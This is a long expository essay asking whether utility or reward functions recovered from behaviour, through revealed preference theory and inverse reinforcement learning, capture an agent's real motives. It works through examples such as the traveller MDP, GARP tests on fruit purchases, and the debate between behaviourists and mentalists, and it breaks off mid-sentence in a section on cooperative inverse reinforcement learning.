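# Revealed preferences and inverse reinforcement learning: do preferences recovered from behaviour capture an agent's motivations?

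## What it means to recover a motive from behaviour

Revealed preference theory, a branch of economics, and inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, both use a record of what an agent did to infer a numerical function that the agent seems to be maximising. Economists call this a utility function, and computer scientists call it a reward function. The agent can be a shopper, a commuter, an animal looking for food or a computer program.

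These numbers may capture the agent's motivation, or motive: the state that causes and explains its choices and would go on doing so in new circumstances. Or they may only summarise its past behaviour, without making the reasons for it any clearer. Both views have defenders, who disagree partly because they use "preference" to mean several different things.

### Preferences and utility

A preference compares two options. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what an agent chose when something else was available. For example, a shopper who takes an apple when she could have had a pear for the same price reveals a preference for the apple. Many such comparisons form a preference ordering, a ranking of all the options with ties allowed, if they are complete and transitive. Completeness requires that for any options X and Y, the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, or Y at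 least as high as X, or both (in which case the agent is indifferent). Transitivity requires that if X ranks at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then X ranks at least as high as Z.

Whether completeness holds depends on what a preference is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, completeness holds automatically, because a person facing two options has to end up doing something. If a preference is a judgement, a person may have none about whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty. So an economist who infers a full ranking from someone's choices may include comparisons that the person never made.

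The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump" argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp 1 to stamp 2, stamp 2 to stamp 3, and stamp 3 to stamp 1, and who will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. After three swaps she has her original stamp back and is thirty cents poorer. The argument assumes, perhaps wrongly, that she will keep paying however much she has already lost.

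A utility function u assigns each option a number, and it represents an agent's ordering if u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the ordering is complete and transitive. Only the order of the numbers matters. If someone ranks Amsterdam last among three holidays, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff first, then 1, 2 and 3 represent that ranking, and so do 1, 2 and 1,000. This is called ordinal utility, and it is unique only up to strictly increasing transformations, which are the renumberings that keep the order.

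Ordinal utilities aren't enough to rank gambles, because they fix only the order of the options. An even chance of options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which is higher than the 2.5 from an even chance of options numbered 0 and 5. But changing the 5 to 10 preserves the order and gives the second gamble the higher average. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, solved this problem by using preferences over lotteries. Suppose the holidaymaker is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have utility 0.75, the lottery's expected utility. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok is 4. Any two such utility functions for the same preferences are related by u′ = a·u + b, where a > 0, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures are.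 Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is therefore unique up to scale and zero point, so only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities reflect the agent's preferences.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent has such a function if and only if its preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if Y ranks between X and Z, some lottery over X and Z is as good as Y. Independence requires that mixing the same chance of the same third prize into two options does not change their ranking.

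People readily violate the independence axiom, as the French economist Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s. Suppose people can take $2,400 for certain or draw one of a hundred tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain money. They then choose between a draw in which 34 of the hundred tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 pay $2,500, with the rest paying nothing. Many choose the draw for $2,500. The second choice is the first with $2,400 removed from the same 66 tickets in both options, so under the independence axiom anyone who preferred the certain money should also prefer the draw for $2,400. No expected utility function fits both choices, at least if the outcomes are only sums of money.

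Economists once thought people made decisions in pursuit of pleasure, and they used "utility" to mean the amount of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody could measure this accurately. Economists came to treat preference as the basic notion instead, and in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining it by choice alone. Modern theorists construct the utility function to fit the preferences, so its numbers don't measure pleasure. Explaining that someone chose Cardiff because it had the higher utility is therefore circular, unless there is some further account of what the preference consists in.

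### A traveller and two towns

The holiday and stamp examples each involve a single choice, but most behaviour is a sequence of actions, each of which changes the options available later. The standard model for sequences is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

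A traveller is in town A or town B. Each day he chooses to stay or move, and he always succeeds. He receives a reward of 1 for each day that ends in B and 0 for each day that ends in A. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward tomorrow counts for 0.9 of the same reward today, a reward the day after for 0.81, and so on.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, so it fully describes the traveller's behaviour in this environment. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onward. A traveller who moves every day and starts in A collects 1, then nothing, then 1 again, and so on, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + …, or about 5.26. If he starts in B, the rewards come a day later and the total is about 4.74.

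He can do better by getting to B and staying there. Let V(s) be the best value available from state s. Bellman's equation sets V(s) equal to the maximum, over the available actions, of the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected V of the next state. From either town, the traveller can end the day in B, which is worth 1 + 0.9·V(B), or in A, which is worth 0.9·V(A). Since the options are the same in both towns, V(A) = V(B). Ending in B is therefore better by 1, so V = 1 + 0.9·V, which gives V = 10 in both towns.

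The action value Q(s, a) is what the traveller gets if he takes action a now and chooses optimally from tomorrow on. The better action in each town leads to B and has a Q of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The worse one leads to A and has a Q of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

| Town | Q of staying | Q of moving |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 9 |

A mistake costs him exactly one day's pay, because he can correct it the next day. An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Q, so it moves him out of A and keeps him in B.

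### The problem in reverse

Reinforcement learning finds a good policy for a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng gave it its first formal treatment two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) states the problem roughly as follows. An observer sees a policy that comes from an unknown reward function R, given the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and has to infer a reward function as similar to R as possible. This wording assumes that R exists. The observer also needs a behavioural model, an assumed rule for how a reward function produces a policy. The simplest rule is that the agent acts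 optimally. Others add noise, so that the agent is more likely to take better actions but doesn't always take the best one. Many reward functions fit any given behaviour. If the observer assumes only that the agent acts optimally, one of them is a reward of zero everywhere, because it makes every policy optimal.

Ng and Russell favoured recovering the reward over copying the policy because they considered the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) similarly argues that a policy suits one environment, and that even slight changes to that environment can affect how well it works. Suppose someone switches the bus signs between the two towns, so that "stay" now takes the traveller away and "move" leaves him where he is. His old policy would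 take him to A and keep him there forever, with no reward. Anyone who knew that he gets a reward of 1 for each day in B could work out the new optimal policy at once.

Ng and Russell had two uses in mind for IRL: apprenticeship, where a machine learns a skill from an expert, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. These uses have different standards for success. Skalse and Abate observe that an engineer who wants a machine to imitate a demonstrator need not care whether the inferred preferences match the demonstrator's true intentions, as long as the imitation works. Someone who wants to understand the demonstrator needs them to match.

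### Four senses of "capturing" motivation

The claim that a recovered utility or reward function captures an agent's motivation can mean at least four things:

1. Representation: the function reproduces the choices the agent has already made.
2. Prediction: it gives the right answer about what the agent will choose in new circumstances.
3. Cause: it describes the state inside the agent that produced the choices.
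4. Endorsement: it ranks outcomes by how good they are for the agent, or by what the agent would stand by on reflection.

Representation is the easiest to achieve. A bonus of 1 for each day in B represents a year's log of the traveller's movements, and so does a fine of 1 for each day in A. (The fine lowers V from 10 to 0 in both towns, but the worse action is still worse by exactly 1.) Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also provides representation. An agent that satisfies the axioms behaves *as if* it maximised expected utility, whether or not anything inside it resembles that calculation. Theorists have often gone further and used such results to say what utilities and degrees of belief are. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that representation theorems cannot do this.

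Predicting what the traveller will do in new circumstances takes more than a reward that fits the log. The bonus and the fine both match his behaviour on every day in the log, but their predictions differ if a third town, C, opens with neither attached to it. Under the bonus he stays in B, but under the fine he has no reason to prefer B to C.

Economists infer preferences from behaviour partly to forecast the effects of changes without close precedent. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) calls models that do this "structural" and distinguishes them from "reduced-form" models, which summarise behaviour. Its example is Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little, so a reduced-form model has little evidence of how people respond to different rates. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car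 owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated other rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. These results depend on the assumption that the recovered preferences stay the same when the tax changes.

A function can be useful in this way even if nobody believes it describes a person's thinking. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, and the routes it recommended were 16 to 24% better on a measure of route quality. These results give little reason to think that drivers have those parameters in their minds.

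The definition of a motive given at the start uses the third sense, cause. It includes prediction, since a motive would go on producing choices in new circumstances, but correct predictions over some range of circumstances do not establish the cause. For example, one traveller may take the B bus because he likes it, while another may have drilled himself years ago to take it and no longer think about it. Their choices could match every day, even after C opens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists regard preference as a kind of judgement that explains choices and is distinct from them. Some philosophers of mind include causation in the definition of preference. On one view in the encyclopedia entry *Preferences*, to prefer health to illness is to have the attitude that would cause one to act in certain ways.

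Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, thinks that neither "behavioural regularity" nor "mental state" fits the way choice theorists and behavioural economists use preferences. He takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on the agent's beliefs and can have many different causes, just as glass and dry biscuit can be fragile for different physical reasons. On his account, the liking and the drilled habit might count as the same preference if they disposed the two travellers to make the same choices. Identifying that preference would allow predictions about new circumstances without settling its internal cause, so Guala's preferences fall somewhere between the second and third senses. He thinks his account also explains why economists are so reluctant to say what preferences are.

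Endorsement is also a separate matter, because people can have motives that do them no good. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man with an implanted device whose dial runs from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may leave the dial alone or turn it up one step, never down, and each step brings him $10,000 and a negligible increase in pain. If he keeps going, he may reach settings so painful that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0. Up to then, his record contains only choices to go higher. A utility function that rises with the dial fits that record perfectly. It may well predict what he does next week, and wanting the money may be what makes him turn the dial. But the function is still a terrible guide to what is good for him, and it leaves out his preference for returning to 0, which he never gets the chance to act on.

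Few philosophers now hold that well-being consists in satisfying just any preference, though a number defend refined versions of this view. In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo attributes a long deadlock in welfare economics to a failure to notice that "preference" has two senses, one closely connected to choice and the other to welfare. If he is right, an economist who recovers preferences from people's choices and then reports on their welfare has switched from the first sense to the second.

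Even if a person wants exactly what is good for her, her choices do not reveal how good it is. Two people may rank the three holidays alike, and both may be indifferent between Bangkok and the lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. Yet Cardiff may be wonderful for one of them and only the least bad of three poor options for the other. Their utility functions are the same up to scale and zero point, so no choice between the holidays, or between lotteries over them, will distinguish the two people.

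## The view that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice

Some economists and philosophers would find nothing missing from the two holidaymakers' utility functions. On their view, the two people have the same preferences because no choice distinguishes them, and how much each enjoys Cardiff is a separate matter.

On this view, once an economist has described someone's choices correctly, there is no further motive to describe. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, calls the view behaviourism and distinguishes it from two practices that are also called revealed preference theory: building utility functions from records of choices, and refusing to consider any other evidence. An economist can do both without believing that preferences *are* patterns of choice. Beck rejects behaviourism but does not object to building the utility functions.

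The claim is also limited to the economist's technical use of the word "preference". A behaviourist can say in everyday conversation that she prefers red wine to white, meaning that she likes it more, without contradicting the claim.

### From Samuelson to "mindless economics"

In his 1938 article, which Guala quotes, Samuelson proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". He derived most of the theory of consumer demand from the single restriction that a buyer who selects one batch of goods over a second does not also select the second over the first. Economists now call this the weak axiom of revealed preference, although Samuelson introduced the phrase "revealed preference" only in 1948.

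The weak axiom was slightly too weak. Ordinal utility theory implies a symmetry in how the prices of two goods affect demand for each other, but the weak axiom does not. Samuelson said at first that he couldn't see why this was important. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom that does imply the symmetry, and Samuelson then said he had always wanted a theory with all the empirical implications of ordinal utility and firmer foundations. Because the two theories now had the same implications for demand, it was unclear whether Samuelson had eliminated preferences or found a way to observe them. Historians still disagree about which he intended.

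Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave the view that preferences are only patterns of choice its best-known slogan in "The case for mindless economics" (2008). In a 2005 version, quoted in Blume and Easley's *Rationality* (2007), they write that in standard economics "the testable implications of a theory are its content". Suppose one theory describes savers as impatient and another describes two brain systems in conflict, but both imply the same saving at every interest rate. By Gul and Pesendorfer's standard, these are the same theory, and a brain scan cannot be evidence for one version over the other. The game theorist Ken Binmore likewise rejects as circular the explanation that someone chose Cardiff because it had the higher utility.

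Economists who distrust appeals to motives can point to evidence that people describe their own motives inaccurately. Fritz Machlup complained in 1946 that what interviewees say about their reasons is unreliable or at least incomplete. Blume and Easley also cite work from 1977 by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, and conclude that people looking back on a decision may have no access to the mental states that guided it. This is a good reason to prefer choices to interviews as evidence, but it doesn't show that people have no motives.

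Generality is a better argument for behaviourism. Economists apply choice theory to households as well as to individuals, and the behaviour of laboratory mice that must work for different types of water fits a demand curve. A household and a mouse have little psychology in common, so a theory that depended on human psychology would have to exclude at least one of them. The philosopher Johanna Thoma adds that economists who treat the mind as a black box can carry on working while psychologists disagree about what is inside. Christopher Clarke, also a philosopher, argues that "preference" in economics is a technical term meaning only that an agent would choose X in certain circumstances where Y was available. He also thinks everyday concepts such as desire are too vague to replace it, because it is unclear, for example, exactly what a desire that "the government" do more about climate change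 causes a person to do.

Beck replies that economists can have this generality without behaviourism. They could follow Franz Dietrich and Christian List, for whom a preference is whatever inner state plays the right causal role, regardless of what it is made of.

### Testing purchases for consistency

Behaviourists need a criterion for when a set of choices forms a pattern, and for purchases they have an exact one. A buyer reveals a preference for one basket of goods over another if she buys it when the other would have cost no more. The preference is strict if the other would have cost less, since she could have bought it and spent the change on more of something. Under the weak axiom, if she reveals a preference for one basket over a different one, she never reveals the opposite preference.

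Suppose an apple costs $1 and a pear costs $2, and a shopper buys one apple and two pears for $5. The next week an apple costs $2 and a pear $1, and she buys two apples and one pear, again for $5. In both weeks the basket she didn't buy would have cost only $4. She has revealed a strict preference for the pear-heavy basket over the apple-heavy one, and then the reverse. No utility function that rises with every extra bit of fruit fits both purchases.

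Suppose instead that an apple costs $3 and a pear $1 when she buys the pear-heavy basket, and that these prices are swapped when she buys the apple-heavy one. She still spends $5 each time, but the other basket would have cost $7, so she couldn't have bought it. Her purchases pass the test because she never had to choose between the two baskets, so passing is weak evidence that she is maximising anything.

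Once there are three goods, checking pairs of purchases isn't enough. Suppose the shopper has $2 a week:

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Price of a plum | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | $3 | an apple |
| 2 | $3 | $2 | $1 | a pear |
| 3 | $1 | $3 | $2 | a plum |

No two of these purchases conflict, yet she has revealed a preference for the apple over the pear, the pear over the plum and the plum over the apple. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such cycles. If a buyer reveals a preference for basket 1 over basket 2, for 2 over 3, and so on up to basket n, then basket 1 must have cost at least as much as basket n when she bought basket n.

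In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases fits some strictly increasing utility function if and only if it satisfies GARP. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets out a proof that goes through a list of inequalities. Let pₖ be the prices at purchase k and xₖ the basket bought. The record satisfies GARP exactly when there are numbers uₖ, and positive numbers λₖ, such that for every pair of purchases j and k:

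uⱼ ≤ uₖ + λₖ · pₖ·(xⱼ − xₖ)

Here uₖ is the utility of basket k, and λₖ is the utility of an extra dollar to the buyer at the time of purchase k. The final term is how much more basket j would have cost than basket k at the prices of purchase k, converted into utility. If j would have been cheaper, this term is negative, and j must have a lower utility than k.

In the shopper's inconsistent record, the basket she didn't buy was $1 cheaper each time than the one she bought. The inequalities are therefore u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive. In the consistent record, the other basket cost $2 more each time, so the inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ + 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 2λ₂, which have many solutions.

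Each solution yields a utility function in which the utility of any basket x is the smallest of the values uₖ + λₖ·pₖ·(x − xₖ) over all the purchases. The table gives three functions, up to an added constant, that fit the shopper's consistent record perfectly. It also shows what each predicts if each fruit costs $1 and she has $3 to spend, assuming the shop will cut fruit in half.

| Utility of a apples and b pears | Basket with the higher utility | Predicted purchase |
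|---|---|---|
| min(3a + b, a + 3b) | Neither | 1.5 apples, 1.5 pears |
| min(3a + b − 2, a + 3b) | Two apples, one pear | 2 apples, 1 pear |
| min(3a + b, a + 3b − 2) | One apple, two pears | 1 apple, 2 pears |

Krishnamurthy predicts a new purchase by finding every basket that would use up the budget and keep the record, including the new purchase, consistent with GARP. For this shopper, the prediction is from one to two apples, with the rest of the money spent on pears. It could turn out to be wrong, since she could buy no apples or three, and making it requires no claims about her psychology.

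But the same two purchases fit a preference for either basket, or for neither. A behaviourist can accept this because, on this view, the shopper's preference depends on what she would choose if she could afford both baskets, and she has not yet had that choice.

More data would narrow the set of functions. Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 1978 that, if there is a limit to how fast utility can change from one basket to the next, the preferences inferred from an ever-growing record converge on a single ordering. But *Recovering utility* (2023) argues that finite choice data aren't enough to recover a utility function, even when a theory guarantees that the function is unique for a given set of preferences. No finite record of this kind can show that a buyer's utility function isn't concave, because if any increasing function fits the record, a concave one does too. The test also works only if we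 assume that more is better. Without that assumption, a utility function with the same value everywhere would fit any purchases, just as a reward of zero makes every policy optimal.

People's purchases often violate the axiom, so economists also measure how badly. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of the purchases that are consistent with one another, which is a half for the inconsistent shopper. To calculate Afriat's index, economists multiply the amount spent on each purchase by the same fraction before comparing baskets, and find the largest fraction at which the purchases satisfy the axiom. Hers is 0.8, because each week she spent $5 and turned down a basket that cost $4. Economists cannot tell from either index whether she made a slip or her tastes changed between the two weeks. A strict behaviourist can only define a slip as a choice that is inconsistent with her others.

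Blume and Easley identify a weak point in the prediction about the $3 budget. If a preference ordering only describes the choices someone has made, an observer can't infer anything from their consistency about a choice she hasn't made. The forecast of one to two apples also assumes that her next purchase will be consistent with the earlier two. That is easy to believe if her tastes persist from week to week, but persisting tastes look a lot like the inner states that behaviourists wanted to avoid. Clarke's definition avoids part of this difficulty by including what she *would* choose, but it doesn't explain why anyone should expect those choices to be consistent.

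### From shoppers to radars

*Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2019) turned Afriat's theorem into a method of inverse reinforcement learning, which Krishnamurthy has since developed at length. A cognitive radar adapts its signals to whatever it is tracking. In one set-up, an adversary's radar divides its time among several drones that the observer controls. The fraction of time it gives each drone plays the part of the quantity bought, and the precision with which it can already predict the drone's position plays the part of the price. The observer can change that precision by making the drone manoeuvre differently. If the radar's responses satisfy GARP, it behaves as if it maximises a utility function, and Afriat's inequalities give a set of candidate functions.

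IRL in the style of Ng and Russell assumes that the agent is optimising, and the observer only watches. Krishnamurthy tests whether the agent is optimising and lets the observer choose the prices. Choosing prices helps with the problem of the $7 baskets, because the observer can look for prices at which an agent that isn't maximising anything would be likely to fail the test. When measurements of the radar are noisy, he uses a statistical test that limits the probability of rejecting a true maximiser to a level set in advance. He then adjusts the drones' manoeuvres so that agents that aren't maximising pass less often.

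Krishnamurthy keeps the whole set of utility functions because he thinks a single estimate would be of little use, since any increasing transformation of it fits equally well. Grześkiewicz (2025), in *Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes*, wants a single function to estimate how demand responds to taxes and prices. Her algorithm, Preference Extraction and Reward Learning (PEARL), starts with a utility function of a chosen form and finds the cheapest basket that the function rates at least as highly as the one the consumer bought. If that basket costs less than the consumer spent, the function implies that the consumer overspent, and the algorithm adjusts it to reduce the difference. On simulated data without noise, PEARL recovered the true parameters when it started with the right form, but nobody can determine that form from a real shopper's receipts. Grześkiewicz also describes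 utility as an intrinsic reward that consumers themselves may not know about, so she uses revealed preference methods without being a behaviourist in Beck's sense.

Krishnamurthy's radar work is awkward for behaviourists. It explains how a radar can give up a little performance to produce responses that only just satisfy Afriat's inequalities, so that an adversary struggles to work out its utility function. The radar's designers know that function and clearly regard it as different from whatever the adversary recovers. A behaviourist could reply that the relevant pattern includes everything the radar would do in other situations, including when nobody is probing it. But that pattern includes far more than any observer could record.

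### Whether a pattern can explain the choices in it

Economists use preferences to explain behaviour as well as to summarise it. They say, for example, that an investor bought a share because she expected its price to rise and wanted to be richer. The objection from causality is that behaviourists can't give such explanations. If someone's preference for vegetarian food just is her choosing it, then "she chose the falafel because she prefers vegetarian food" amounts to "she chose it because she chose it", and nothing causes itself. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of the main critics of behaviourism, takes preferences to be overall comparative evaluations of the options, which together with beliefs cause choices.

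Kate Vredenburgh has defended behaviourism here, following a suggestion by Carl Craver and Anna Alexandrova. She relies on the interventionist account of causation, under which X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. One choice can cause another in this sense. For example, someone who hadn't turned on the gas wouldn't have lit the stove. So perhaps one part of a pattern of choices can explain another part.

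Beck tests the proposal on the independence axiom, by which someone who chooses coffee over tea should also choose a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea. For the behaviourist's explanation to work, the choice of drink must itself cause the choice of coin toss. But if an intervention changed only the choice of drink, so that she took the tea, whatever had led her to choose coffee would still be there and would still lead her to choose the coin toss for coffee. The choices match because they have a common cause. Similarly, a barometer falls before a storm because low air pressure affects both, so moving the needle back up doesn't prevent the storm.

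A behaviourist could insist that an intervention on the choice should also change whatever underlies it. Beck replies that this position would hardly differ from the view that preferences are inner states. That seems right, so the interventionist defence gives behaviourism little support.

Vredenburgh also discusses a more promising reply, which treats a preference as a set of claims of the form "in context K, the agent chooses x". Suppose Tony, a character in Guala's examples, usually eats at Pizza Vesuvio but would go elsewhere if it charged five dollars more. On this view, the price rise would cause him to switch, and his preference is the rule that connects prices to restaurants, which doesn't have to cause anything itself. Beck accepts that contexts cause choices and that economists can sometimes restate their claims in this way, but thinks the context will often have to include expectations.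 In Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms, for example, people prefer to follow a norm provided they expect others to follow it and to expect them to follow it too. Including expectations brings back the psychology that behaviourists set out to avoid. This is one case of a wider objection from belief, which Thoma tries to meet by allowing beliefs into the theory while keeping motives out.

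The reply works when the context is just a price, but it limits what a behaviourist can explain. If Vince keeps eating at Vesuvio after the price rise and Tony doesn't, a behaviourist can record that they follow different rules but can't say why.

Thoma doubts that economists would gain much by treating preferences as more than patterns of choice. She describes a woman who normally drinks coffee because she likes the taste, but drinks tea before an important meeting to calm her nerves. To fit both habits into one consistent ranking, an economist has to define the options very finely, for example as "tea before an important meeting". Thoma argues that people rarely form such detailed attitudes before choosing a drink, and that if "preference" means the whole process behind the choice, citing it explains nothing. It would be simpler to treat the preference as a pattern of choice.

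Beck uses the same example against her. Suppose an economist sees this woman only on days without meetings, and assigns coffee a higher utility than tea. The function fits every choice the economist has recorded, but it is false as a description of what produces the woman's choices, because the real process would respond to a meeting. Beck concludes that a utility function read as a description of the process is informative, because it rules out any process that could produce only some of the choices it implies. This adds little to explaining one cup of coffee but a good deal to explaining a long series of choices.

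The example refutes the view that preferences are the choices an agent has actually made. It is less of a problem for Clarke, who can also reject the economist's function because the woman *would* choose tea before a meeting. But Clarke's version includes no account of what makes claims about what she would choose true. Any such account, however minimal, must attribute to the agent some property that underlies her choices.

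### Preferences as dispositions

Guala's view that preferences are dispositions is a compromise of this kind. By his definition, an agent is disposed to do B in circumstances C if it has causal properties that make it do B when C occurs. For a preference, C includes the agent's beliefs, and the causal properties can be almost anything.

Guala describes Tony, who once got ill from eating pepperoni pizza. The first time someone offers it again, a gut feeling puts him off. The second time, he feels nothing but remembers the illness and decides against it. By the third time, he refuses out of habit, without thinking. Guala attributes all three refusals to the same preference, although a different mechanism produced each.

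The mechanism behind a pattern of choice may not be psychological. A buyer comparing three cars, X, Y and Z, on comfort, speed and price might save effort by picking whichever of two cars wins on more counts. If X beats Y on comfort and speed, Y beats Z on comfort and price, and Z beats X on speed and price, he will prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A hiring committee of three can produce the same kind of cycle over three candidates, because different majorities form in each pairwise vote. The buyer's cycle comes from a mental shortcut, but the committee's comes from its voting rules, so changing those rules might remove it, while describing the candidates differently won't.

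Knowing Tony's preferences helps an economist to predict his choices, just as knowing that a vase is fragile leads people to handle it carefully even if they don't know how it would break. Explaining a choice by a disposition such as a preference can still seem as empty as the answer Molière mocked, that opium sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", and Guala agrees that such an explanation is useless to anyone who wants to know the mechanism.

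Such predictions are reliable only while the different mechanisms lead to the same behaviour. Suppose Tony learns that the salad made him ill. His reasoned refusal should end at once, but the gut feeling might fade only after he has eaten pizza a few times, and the habit could last for years. It would then be unclear whether he ever had one preference or three that happened to agree. Guala partly allows for this, since he thinks that knowing the underlying causes usually helps economists describe a disposition correctly.

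## The view that behaviour is evidence of a hidden reward

Mentalists go further than Guala and hold that a preference is a real state of the agent, that it is one of the causes of a choice, and that choices are evidence of it. Researchers usually state the IRL problem in the same way, with the reward as the real state and behaviour as the evidence.

### Preferences and electrons

Dietrich and List (2016) defend this view in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* by comparing preferences with electrons. Physicists can't observe electrons directly, but they see the trails of droplets that electrons leave in a cloud chamber, and they believe in electrons because their best theory of such trails includes them. Dietrich and List argue that economists should likewise believe, at least provisionally, in preference orderings, utility functions and subjective probabilities, because the best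 economic theories of choice include them.

The argument has three premises:

1. The best theories of economic decisions are committed to something that plays the role of preferences and beliefs.
2. In a normal science, people should provisionally treat whatever the best theory is committed to as real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theory.
3. Economics is a normal science.

In the technical sense used here, a theory is "committed" to whatever appears in every admissible interpretation that makes the theory true. Particle physics was committed to the Higgs boson in this sense long before anyone detected one.

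Dietrich and List think that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, choices can be an economist's only evidence for a theory about something else, as the word "revealed" suggests. Mentalism also doesn't require economists to study brains, and Dietrich and List reject attempts to replace economic theory with neuroscience.

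Dietrich and List use an example from Amartya Sen to show that the dispute has practical consequences. A man who takes the largest apple at home is a guest at a dinner party. He takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when offered only the medium and the small. No ranking of the apples fits both choices. He may have preferences about apples *in a context*, he may be following a rule of politeness, or he may want his host's approval, and all three could produce the same choices at this table. Gul and Pesendorfer would count explanations that always implied the same choices as one theory, but Dietrich and List think that one can be right and the others wrong. His honest answers to questions, or his choices in situations nobody has yet observed, could reveal the difference.

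The second premise is open to challenge. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen holds that a scientist can accept a theory because it fits everything observable, without believing in its unobservable parts. An economist who agrees can use utility functions and stay neutral about whether preferences exist. But she would then also have to stay neutral about whether electrons exist, and few economists want to do that.

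A bigger problem for IRL is that the argument only gives a reason to believe in some state that plays the role of a preference. It doesn't show that this state is a single function that the agent maximises, as IRL needs it to be, and Dietrich and List explicitly deny that economic theories must take that form. In Herbert Simon's rival theory of satisficing, for example, people search only until they find an option that is good enough. If satisficing turned out to be the best theory, economists would have the same reason to believe in standards of "good enough", and a reward function fitted to a satisficer's behaviour would not describe any state inside her.

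### Why look for a reward instead of copying the behaviour?

Ng and Russell valued reward functions partly for being succinct, and in a road network a reward function can be much smaller than a set of policies. Suppose a town has 1,000 stretches of road, with three possible turns at the end of each. A table with a reward for every turn has 3,000 entries. A table of policies needs 3,000 entries for each of the 1,000 possible destinations, or three million in total, because the best turn depends on where the driver is going. Barnes, Abueg, Lange and colleagues (2023) used this difference in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. Their network has 200 million states, and once they have a reward for each piece of road, an ordinary search algorithm can find the best route to any destination.

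A realist can treat the compactness of a reward description as evidence that the reward is real. If a short list of likes and dislikes generates thousands of different routes, perhaps drivers really have those likes and dislikes. But the path of light from air into water also has a very compact description, since light takes the quickest path, at least in simple cases, and nobody concludes that light wants to save time. Brevity is a reason to prefer one representation to another, but inferring a motive from it requires a further argument.

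Structural econometrics provides one reason to infer preferences from behaviour. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that statistical relationships between policy and behaviour may break down when the policy changes, because people adapt. An economist who knows what people want can work out how they will adapt, even to an unprecedented change, such as a large cut in the Danish car tax.

This is a better argument than brevity, because a motive would keep operating after the change, while a summary of the behaviour might no longer hold. But it establishes only that something stable lies behind the behaviour. Light, which has no motives, also follows the same principle in a newly invented type of glass.

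### What an assistant needs to know

The designer of a reinforcement learning system has to supply a reward function, which can be surprisingly hard. Rawat and Rust borrow the examples of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, where it is difficult to say exactly what the robot should be rewarded for. A simple reward may leave out much of what people care about. In a 2021 study that Rawat and Rust cite, racing agents with a reward based on lap times matched human speeds but controlled the car in a fundamentally different way from humans.

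Russell turned this into an argument about the safety of AI in general. A machine that is good at pursuing its objective will also pursue any mistake in it effectively. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposed that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them.

Copying people's behaviour would not be enough. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, observes that a robot that watches someone get her morning coffee should want her to have coffee, rather than want it for itself. The paper models the situation as a game in which the human and the robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot has to infer the reward from what she does, and she can choose her actions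 with this in mind.

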